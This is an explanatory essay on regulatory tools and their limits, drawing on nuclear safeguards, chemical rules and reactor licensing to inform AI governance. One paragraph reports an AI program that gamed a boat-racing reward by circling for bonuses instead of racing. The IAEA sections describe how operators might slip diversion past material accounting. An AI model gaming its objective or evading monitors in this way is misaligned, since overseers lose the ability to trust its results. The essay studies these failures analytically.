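# Licensing, monitoring, capability evaluation and reporting: how general regulatory tools have worked on nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, and their limits for AI

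## What technology-agnostic regulation is and which tools it uses

Technology-agnostic regulation sets rules about a risk, a purpose or an effect, so that the rules still apply when the design of the technology changes. A ban on leaded petrol covers one product, while the treaty ban on holding any toxic chemical for a hostile purpose (the general purpose criterion) also covers chemicals that nobody has made yet. Since the first plans for international control of nuclear energy in 1946, governments have tried broad rules like this, usually mixed with narrower ones, on nuclear material, industrial chemicals and pathogens. Legislators now want to apply that experience to artificial intelligence (AI), where the hazard is software whose abilities even its makers cannot fully predict.

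Regulators in many fields use the same four tools: licensing, monitoring, capability evaluation and reporting. Under licensing, the law bans an activity for anyone who lacks prior permission, and the authority can attach conditions to the permission or withdraw it. Monitoring is the continuing observation of what those with permission do, through accounts, instruments or inspectors. Capability evaluation tests what a product, an organism or an AI model can do, and the result decides which rules apply to it. Reporting is a duty to disclose what went wrong, and often also to tell an authority or the public about ordinary activities and known risks. Much of the appeal of these tools is that an authority can hire inspectors, equip a laboratory and open an incident file before the technology has been built.

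### One product under all four tools

Ardolene is a hypothetical solvent that strips old coatings off aircraft parts. Its vapour damages the lungs. It also reacts with a common sealant to give off a far more poisonous gas, which a hostile buyer could use as a weapon, but nobody knows this yet. The reaction would make Ardolene dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses.

A licensing rule requires a firm to show that it has proper ventilation and trained staff before it makes its first batch. The authority refuses applicants with inadequate facilities. But it does not hear from makers who never apply, and it learns little from the original licence about the safety of a firm that cuts its maintenance budget two years later.

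Monitoring catches the budget cut because readings from the plant's air sensors start to rise. It may also catch theft. If the plant made 1,000 drums and can account for only 960, the firm has to explain the missing 40. But inspectors visit only the sites they know about. If the firm hid a second plant that it had a duty to disclose, which arms control specialists call an undeclared activity, that plant would have no sensors. The sensors at the declared plant detect only the vapour they were designed to detect, so they would miss the poisonous gas from the sealant.

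A laboratory could find that gas by mixing samples of Ardolene with a list of other substances. If the list includes the sealant, the authority learns of the danger before anyone sells the product and moves it into a stricter class. Otherwise Ardolene passes despite the danger, so a clean result doesn't prove that a product is safe.

If three mechanics then fall ill in a hangar, the employer must report the cases to the authority, which can warn every other hangar the same week. Reporting is the best tool for detecting a danger that nobody imagined, but it works only after someone is hurt, and only if a doctor connects the illness with the solvent and the employer records it. It is therefore a poor safeguard against a hazard whose first accident might kill a hundred thousand people.

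All of these tools are hard to apply to someone who makes a hazardous technology in secret, because that person appears in no licence register, keeps no accounts for inspectors, submits no samples and files no reports.

### Prescribing a design, a result or a way of managing

A licence or an inspection still needs a standard that sets out what the firm must do. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort these standards by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes the action itself, such as fitting a particular carbon filter in every Ardolene plant. A performance-based rule sets the result, such as a ceiling on vapour in the workroom air, and lets the firm choose how to reach it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study how vapour could escape, choose its own limits and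 controls, write them down and check that they hold.

In their analysis, the type of rule that suits a problem depends on how cheaply the government can measure the harm (or something closely correlated with it) and how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time. If firms run similar plants and the technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good design and impose it. If the harm is easy to measure, a performance rule is workable and generally cheaper, since each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. The argument for management-based rules is strongest, other things being equal, when firms differ and the harm is hard to measure.

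Their example is bacteria in meat. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture instead required meat and poultry plants to identify the stages where contamination could enter, pick the points where they could control it, set a limit for each and keep records. The department does not approve these plans in advance, but its inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples.

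A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, seems to pose the same difficulty for regulators as the bacteria. The technology changes within months, and nobody can measure the harm it might do. Management-based rules are therefore a natural choice for AI, but the analysis identifies only where they have an advantage over the alternatives. They may be better than two bad options and still achieve little. For them to work, a firm has to take the public goal seriously when it plans, and then follow the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to write a plan for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but did not require firms to carry it out. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the results of such strategies too small or unreliable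 to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Safety cases, the structured arguments by which operators show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, tie the plan more closely to permission to operate.

In this scheme, Coglianese and Lazer treat mandatory disclosure as a goal in its own right when it is meant to inform the public, and as a basic management-based rule when it is meant to make managers examine what their own firm is doing.

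### Why regulate before the harm at all

Instead of regulating Ardolene's makers, a government could let injured mechanics sue them. The standard analysis of that choice is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It lists four considerations: what the authority and the firms each know about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm it does, whether anyone would sue the firm, and administrative costs.

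A formal model in a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how the first three interact. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x)·h.

A firm that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else:

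x + p(x)·q·min(h, y),

where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the value of the firm's assets, since it cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose Ardolene's maker has assets of $50 million, could cause $1 billion of harm, and faces an even chance of a suit. It will then choose its precautions as if the harm at stake were $25 million, a fortieth of the true figure. Shavell notes that large firms too can do harm out of proportion to their assets, and that suits are least likely for health and environmental damage, where the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace.

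Regulation avoids that dilution because the firm must meet the standard whether or not anyone sues. But the regulator in the model cannot observe each firm's h, so it sets one standard for all firms based on the average risk. As a result, firms that are safer than average spend too much on care, while more dangerous firms spend too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when firms pose similar risks. Otherwise, liability works better.

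Knowledge does not always favour the firm, however. In an extension of the model the regulator knows something about the hazard that the firms do not, and a standard can then correct for firms that underestimate the danger. (With Ardolene and the sealant neither side knows, and both methods fail until a test or an illness turns up the reaction.)

The two methods can also work together. When the threat of suit is weakened but still has some force, the best arrangement in the model is a regulatory standard lower than regulation alone would need, with liability leading riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires. When the threat is very weak, liability adds nothing, and the standard should be the same as under regulation alone.

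Administrative costs favour negligence liability over regulation. A regulator checks conduct whether or not harm occurs, while a court applying a negligence rule looks only at cases where it did. Shavell (2012) shows in another stylised model that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce. That saving is much less attractive for a harm that would bankrupt the firm and leave most victims unpaid than it is for car accidents. The 1983 model also leaves out budget fights and industry lobbying, so its regulator makes mistakes only through ignorance.

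### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Regulators who want rules in place before harm occurs have to write them while the technology is still changing, and lawyers have argued for decades about how general the wording should be. The usual slogan is technology neutrality, which Thompson (2015), in *The Neutralization of Harmony*, describes as roughly the idea that law should not pick technological winners and losers. The EU wrote it into its telecommunications rules in 2002, under which national regulators were to consider the desirability of regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology (quoted in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*).

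Supporters of technology-agnostic regulation want the market to choose between technologies, and they want laws that last. The best evidence for the second argument is what happened to laws written for specific technologies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, describes one example, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and built a detailed royalty scheme around them, with a definition that left out recordings on computer hard drives. Digital tape never became popular. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the device, and the statute was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

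The first objection is that "technology neutrality" has no single meaning. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined it as one of several one-liners in information and communications technology policy, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that its advocates use it in different senses. It can mean that a rule states a result and leaves the means open, or that the state does not favour one rival technology over another. A rule can easily fit the first meaning but not the second. For example, an emissions limit that names no technology still favours one type of engine if no other type can meet it.

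Broad wording also covers people it was never meant to cover. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to any computer "without authorization". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that, read literally, the act makes criminals of people who share a password with a partner, and prosecutors did bring cases over breaches of a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the reading. The same paper counts the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as another failure. Its drafters had physical decoding boxes in mind but banned any "technology, product, service, device" built mainly for piracy, and courts then applied the ban to computer code and even to hyperlinks, which raised free-speech problems. That verdict is debatable, because the boxes never arrived and pirates used software instead, which a law confined to boxes would have missed.

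A third difficulty is that general words carry assumptions from the time of writing. The Dutch law of embezzlement protected "goods", a very neutral term. But when a network manager copied his employer's files without permission, the Dutch Supreme Court held that computer data were not goods, because the owner of copied data still has them. Neutral drafting therefore leaves the decision about a new technology to a court or an agency, which makes it later and case by case. This is often worthwhile for a fast-moving hazard, provided that the court or agency understands the hazard and acts in time.

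### Proxies, and how they come loose

No tool can be fully technology-agnostic, because nobody can count, inspect or test danger directly. Each tool needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. A licensing law needs a list or an amount above which a firm must apply for a licence. Inspectors read accounts and gauges, and evaluators read test scores. A reporting duty needs a definition of an incident, such as a number of injuries or litres spilled.

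*The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses its title to name what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The program never finished the course, because it scored higher by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over, even as it crashed into other boats.

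Legal rules can cover too much or too little for their purpose. If a park bans vehicles to keep out diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive because it also stops vehicles that emit none. If the aim is to keep out loud music, the ban is underinclusive because people can still carry in speakers. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though driving at 60 is sometimes safe and driving at 50 is sometimes not.

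The misfit causes more serious trouble when it grows after the rule is in force, sometimes because an adversary finds a gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit, which the treaty did not prohibit. The United States had to extend its early-warning systems, and a better-drafted ban followed only in 1979.

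A threshold can also become outdated without anyone cheating, because technology improves. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, as a proxy for machines that could help a hostile state design missiles or nuclear weapons. According to the LawAI paper, the threshold rose to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three more times in 2000 to reach 85,000 million, more than four hundred times the original. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the measure no longer tracked the danger, but the government kept controls based on it until 2006.

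AI rules have relied on a similar number, training compute, which is the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By 2024 both the United States and the EU had adopted training compute thresholds that triggered duties such as reporting and capability evaluation (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the measure as the best available first filter but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* gives one reason to expect drift: banks generally want to grow, so a rule triggered by a bank's size fits its business incentives, whereas every AI developer would like to cut computing costs even if no regulator existed.

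None of the available remedies is strong. A few laws use no proxy. The US antitrust statute, for example, bans combinations in restraint of trade, which has led to long arguments about what those words cover. A legislature can state a rule's purpose in its text so that courts interpret the proxy accordingly, but the LawAI paper finds little empirical evidence either way on whether such clauses work. The legislature can also require periodic reviews, though agencies often treat them as a formality, or let the regulator change the threshold quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia altered its products to fall outside the rule and kept selling there. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limit, she would control it "the very next day". The rule covering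 Nvidia's altered chips came out in October 2023, a year after the first.

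## Nuclear material accounts and inspections of declared sites, 1946 to 1990

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a plant operator can weigh both. This gives nuclear regulators a better proxy for danger than most regulators have, because a state without the material cannot have the weapon. But the first people the US government asked to design an international control system concluded that counting and inspecting would not be enough.

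### The 1946 argument against relying on inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to the new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. They gave their answer that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

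*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* first considered a scheme in which nations would promise not to make bombs, keep their own atomic industries and admit inspectors. It rejected the scheme because of national rivalry and "the impossibility of policing the resulting competition through inspection alone". The problem was that power and bomb programmes share most of their steps. Both start with uranium ore, and a plant that enriches uranium or makes plutonium for reactors can do the same for weapons. If every nation may run such plants, each can lawfully come close to making a bomb and has reason to fear that a rival will take the last step first. Inspectors then have to judge what a plant is for, in a country whose government may be trying to mislead them. They would also have to know the technology as well as the engineers they were watching, and the report doubted that enough able people would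 make a career of policing.

They proposed instead to put the dangerous activities under an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and the large plutonium reactors. Nations could still do safer work, such as medical research with isotopes, under its licence. Inspection would be much easier, because any enrichment plant run by a nation would be a violation and inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized those on its soil, other countries would have a clear warning.

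The scheme needed a firm line between dangerous and safe activities, and the consultants were too hopeful about drawing one. They expected that chemists could "denature" bomb material by mixing in isotopes that would make it hard to use in a weapon. This works for uranium but mostly not for plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now treats almost every isotopic mixture of plutonium as usable in a bomb.

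Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the UN in June 1946. He kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons before discussing controls, and that the permanent members keep their veto. The commission approved the American approach at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution there endorsing it.

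Baruch's clause on the veto made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse, but Stalin would probably have refused the original plan too. The Soviet Union already had a secret bomb programme, and that plan would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet uranium.

### The weaker bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its Statute came into force in July 1957 and created the IAEA, which proposals for an international AI agency often take as their model. The IAEA owned no mines and ran no enrichment plants. It had to both promote nuclear energy and check that its help did not "further any military purpose".

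At first those checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, covered only what it had supplied or what states asked it to cover. A state could accept inspection of one imported reactor and run another beside it without inspection. The agency carried out its first field inspection in 1962.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from March 1970, extended the checks to whole countries. It let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons while they undertook to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other party gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. In return, those states kept what the treaty calls an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy. A government could therefore enrich uranium or separate plutonium in its own plants as long as it let inspectors in, an arrangement the 1946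 consultants had thought unworkable.

The treaty left the details to agreements between each state and the IAEA. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022), the agency's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee to negotiate what those agreements should contain. The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

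Much of the text protects the inspected state. It requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and it allows a state to shield commercially sensitive processes. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons had worried that inspections would put their nuclear firms at a disadvantage. Partly to ease that worry, the five nuclear-weapon states later volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection.

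Under the agreement, diversion includes removing material from peaceful use for weapons "or for purposes unknown". If plutonium is missing and the state cannot explain where it went, the agency can find diversion without showing that a bomb exists or that anyone planned one.

### From declaration to conclusion

The process starts with a declaration by the state, which must send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The state also describes each plant's layout, its process and where the material will be, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description. INFCIRC/153 leaves out mines and ore mills. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, whereas the 1946 consultants had wanted control from the mine onwards.

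The agency next divides the plant into material balance areas. Each is a zone, such as a building or part of one, where staff can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of everything inside. The state can ask for a special area around a secret process step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without watching the step.

The operator then measures the material, and inspectors check the results. At most reactors this largely means counting, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that nobody opens. Measurement is much harder at plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, where staff weigh containers, send samples for chemical analysis, or measure the neutrons and gamma rays that the material gives off.

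Inspectors cannot repeat every measurement, so they take a random sample. In its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives a formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

N is the number of containers, β is the chance the agency will accept of missing a theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get enough for a bomb. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, and the agency wants to detect the loss of 8 kg. A thief would have to empty four cans to take that much. Inspectors must check 88 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, or 11 cans for a 20% chance. The glossary lists both percentages as standard levels of effort.

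An operator who knows the formula could take 40 grams from every can instead. Each can would then be only 2% short, and a quick radiation reading might not show it. The agency therefore divides its sample between fast, rough checks on many items and slow, precise ones on a few.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container. If the seal is intact, inspectors can usually accept the earlier measurement, which saves a great deal of work with spent fuel or sealed stores. Cameras record the places through which material could leave. If a seal is broken or the recording has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again, although neither proves theft, and seals sometimes break by accident.

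During routine inspections, the agency's staff may read the plant's records but may go only to "strategic points" agreed between the agency and the state. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but the agency may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also limits inspections of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year. For a large plutonium plant, the yearly limit in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of its stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant handling 8,000 kg could therefore receive about 2,700 inspector-days, the work of about nine full-time inspectors.

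At the end of the accounting period, the agency compares the records with its own measurements, tests whether measurement error could explain any gap, and sends the state its conclusions. If the Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to correct the breach and informs the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. The finding itself can be disputed because the agency's basic documents use different terms, which VCDNP notes has led to debate about the provisions on non-compliance.

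### How much material, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 aims at the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", and the agency had to turn both "timely" and "significant" into numbers. The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount includes what a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing. The agency based its time limits on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

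| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

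These quantities are working figures, and a skilled designer might need less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Using the same figures for every country has still helped the agency a great deal, because it can decide sample sizes or how often inspectors visit without first deciding how far it trusts a particular government.

The IAEA's time limits rest on the severe assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including secret workshops, and lacks only the plutonium or uranium. The goals do not fully follow from that assumption, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. The one-month goal is easier to defend for powders and solutions, and it is most suitable where inspectors can rely on seals and cameras between visits.

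### Material unaccounted for

The central calculation in nuclear accounting compares the stock that the books predict with the stock that staff actually find. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If staff find only 585 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kg, almost two significant quantities. At a reactor, where staff count whole fuel assemblies, any gap points to an error or missing fuel. But the accounts of a plant that handles powders and liquids will never balance exactly, because each measurement is slightly wrong and some material stays in the pipes and filters.

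So the agency has to ask how large a gap honest measurement could produce. In the 1970s it drew up expected values from operating experience, and for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel the figure was a relative standard deviation of 1%. If the plant handles 8,000 kg a year, the standard error of its annual balance is

σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities. The missing 15 kg is less than a fifth of this, so the annual account gives inspectors no reason to think that anyone took it, and no proof that nobody did.

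How much would someone have to take before the account revealed it? With no theft, the MUF varies around zero with a standard error of 80 kg, roughly along a normal curve. If the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest years, it should raise the alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645σ, which is 132 kg. Now suppose that someone removes a quantity M. The MUF then varies around M instead of zero. For a 95% chance that it exceeds 132 kg, M has to lie another 1.645σ above the alarm level:

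M = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3σ ≈ 263 kg.

By the agency's measure, 263 kg of plutonium is enough for about 33 bombs. A loss of 8 kg, one "significant quantity", would have about a 6% chance of triggering the alarm, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. To detect that loss as reliably as the test detects a loss of 263 kg, the plant would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

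The agency also cannot simply lower the alarm level. Every false alarm suggests that a government may have taken bomb material, and the agency has to investigate each one. Its 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate, stricter than the 5% in this calculation. At 1%, the loss that the test detects with 95% probability rises to about 318 kg.

A dishonest operator could remove material without falsifying the books, by leaving the MUF in the accounts and attributing it to measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF". The 1% figure is a general value for plutonium separation, and some plants do better, but even a tenfold improvement would leave this plant with a standard error of one significant quantity.

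Closing the accounts more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the plant closes its accounts every month, it handles about 667 kg in each period and the standard error falls to roughly 6.7 kg, on the simplifying assumption that the error stays at 1% of throughput. The test would then detect a loss of 22 kg within a month, compared with 263 kg for annual accounts, though 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities. More frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a plant with no missing material has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests.

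Monthly accounts help less against slow theft. Random errors partly cancel over the year, but a scale that always reads slightly high produces the same error every month, and those errors add up. If all the error were of this kind, the yearly total would still be uncertain by 80 kg. A thief could take less than a kilogram a month and have one significant quantity within the year.

### Plutonium stuck in a Japanese plant

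A plant that opened at Tokai, Japan, in 1988 made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. In 1994 news broke that about 70 kg of its plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up outside the containers where staff could measure it properly. The operator said fine powder had settled inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

This was an ordinary problem, which the IAEA calls hold-up. Operators can estimate hold-up from models or from the radiation that comes through the equipment, but the IAEA warns that the models are usually less accurate than normal accounting measurements. An error of 12% in an estimate of 70 kg would be enough to hide a significant quantity. At Tokai the operator eventually dismantled and cleaned equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the hold-up to less than 10 kg. Recovering so much of the powder made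 the innocent explanation very likely, but it took more than two years, and the agency's goal for this kind of material was one month.

Because the accounts at such plants are weak, the agency combines them with other evidence. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the exits, and seals protect material that inspectors have already measured. In large plants the operator may also keep nearly continuous accounts (near-real-time accountancy), with a record for each item and an estimate of the material in each piece of equipment. An operator who wants to steal plutonium then has to both hide the loss in the accounts and get the material past the detectors without leaving a trace, which is much harder than doing either alone.

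However, seals and cameras help show that nothing left through a watched exit, but they do not show how much plutonium is inside a pipe. Their evidence is also only as reliable as the agency's knowledge of the building, so the IAEA needs accurate plans of the plant and must check them again whenever the operator alters the equipment. The IAEA also hopes that the risk of discovery will deter states from trying to divert material, though it admits that deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable".

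### Sites that a state does not declare

The safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it, but inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points in declared plants. To go elsewhere, they needed a special inspection, which required consulting the government they suspected. Until the rules changed in 1992, a state also did not have to send design information about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so it could lawfully build almost the whole plant before telling the agency.

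The system's designers allowed for governments that might cheat with false records, dummy fuel, or plutonium borrowed from another site for the day of an inspection. They set time limits in case a state had secret workshops ready to turn stolen material into bomb parts. But they assumed the material would come from a declared plant, where its removal would leave a gap in the accounts. A state that processed its own uranium and enriched it at a hidden site would leave no such gap, as inspectors learned in Iraq in 1991. The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 to widen its access.

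## Licensing by proof of safety, 1954 to 2026

IAEA safeguards are meant to detect governments that take nuclear material for bombs, while national regulators deal with the risk of accidents. They require a reactor's owner to show that it will be safe before it runs, which is harder than supplying a set of accounts. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing the next year. The NRC must find "reasonable assurance", rather than certainty, that a plant will adequately protect the public.

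### Permission to build and permission to run

The AEC's 1956 rules, known as Part 50, divide licensing into two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit, and its main evidence is a safety analysis report, which describes the reactor and its site, analyzes hypothetical accidents and explains what would prevent each one or limit the damage. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, NRC staff then check the design, the site's geology and weather, the emergency plans and the company's technical competence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, reviews the application separately and reports to the NRC's five commissioners. The law also requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit, and local residents can petition to take part as full parties.

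During construction the company files a final report with the finished design and the operating procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again, and the NRC holds a second hearing only if someone with an interest in the outcome requests it. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* records that the two agencies had issued 126 operating licences by the early 2000s, and that about 100 other plants had started the process without completing it. It attributes the incomplete cases only to "various reasons", so the figure does not show how often regulators were the cause.

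Under this system a company could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. According to NEI, the industry's trade body, the NRC created a second route, Part 52, in 1989 because of this risk. A combined licence under Part 52 authorises construction and, subject to conditions, operation. It lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC allows operation only after verifying the results. Anyone who requests a hearing at that stage must show that the plant has not met these requirements or will not meet them.

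Companies can also settle questions in advance. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years, and a design certification approves a standard reactor for 15. Later applicants can rely on both without having the same questions reviewed again. This makes licensing more predictable, but it also makes it harder for the NRC to change its mind. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified, or if adequate protection of the public requires the change.

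An owner who wants to change the conditions of a licence needs an amendment. Under *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment* in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, the NRC asks whether the change would significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident already studied, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a safety margin. If the answer to all three is no, the agency can approve the change without first holding a hearing. The owner's proof of safety also has to remain true after the NRC has accepted it. Under the NRC's *§ 50.100 Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses*, the agency can suspend or revoke a licence if the owner made a materially false statement or broke the licence terms, or if the agency discovers conditions that would have justified refusing the original application.

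### Rules written for water-cooled reactors

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its fuel. The worst danger in these plants is that the water escapes and the solid fuel melts, so the detailed rules in Part 50 focus on emergency cooling and a strong building to contain steam and radioactive material.

Those rules fit other reactors badly. Some designs use molten salt as the coolant, at close to ordinary air pressure, and have no large volume of steam to contain. If the fuel is dissolved in the salt, it is already liquid, so a rule about preventing it from melting makes no sense. The designer still had to meet such a rule or ask for an exemption. According to the NRC's *Part 53*, the agency told Congress in 2012 that its safety philosophy applied to every type of reactor, but that the "specific and prescriptive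 aspects" of its rules focused on light-water plants.

The NRC could still approve other designs under the old rules. In December 2023 it used Part 50 to approve construction of Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt. But developers had to argue for each exemption separately, without knowing whether they would get it. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a new company whose investors want to know when it will have something to sell.

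### From worst cases to probabilities

At first the AEC's safety advisers relied on distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives their formula for the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

A 250,000-kilowatt reactor needed an exclusion radius of five miles. A large modern reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles, and few sites near a city could provide that.

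Regulators turned instead to design-basis accidents, which are failures that engineers consider credible, such as a burst cooling pipe or the loss of outside electricity. The designer must show that the plant can cope with each one. This gives applicants a clear target. But engineers decided what was credible largely by judgement, and they had no good way to estimate the chance of an accident not on the list.

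Early attempts to calculate that chance went badly. In the mid-1960s one contractor told the AEC that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The AEC published neither estimate, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

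Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, the method that eventually emerged, to identify what can go wrong and estimate how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They start with a disturbance and draw an event tree, which branches at each barrier depending on whether it works. They estimate each barrier's chance of failure with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure rates of its valves, pumps and power supplies.

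E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee in 1969, estimated that a disturbance such as a loss of feedwater happened about once a year at each plant, and that the emergency shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 demands. Suppose also that a backup system fails once in 100 demands and the containment building once in 10.

| What happens | Calculation | Times per reactor per year | Consequence |
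|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown works | 1 × 0.999 | 0.999 | No damage |
| Shutdown fails, backup works | 1 × 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | No serious damage |
| Both fail, containment holds | 1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 | Melted fuel, small release |
| All three fail | 1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 | Large release of radioactivity |

With 1,000 such reactors, this sequence would melt a reactor's fuel about once a century and cause a large release about once in 1,000 years. AEC staff had an informal goal of one in a million per year for all major accidents combined, and a tenth of that for any single sequence. This plant would miss the single-sequence goal by a factor of ten, and the designer can see from the tree that a backup ten times more reliable would meet it.

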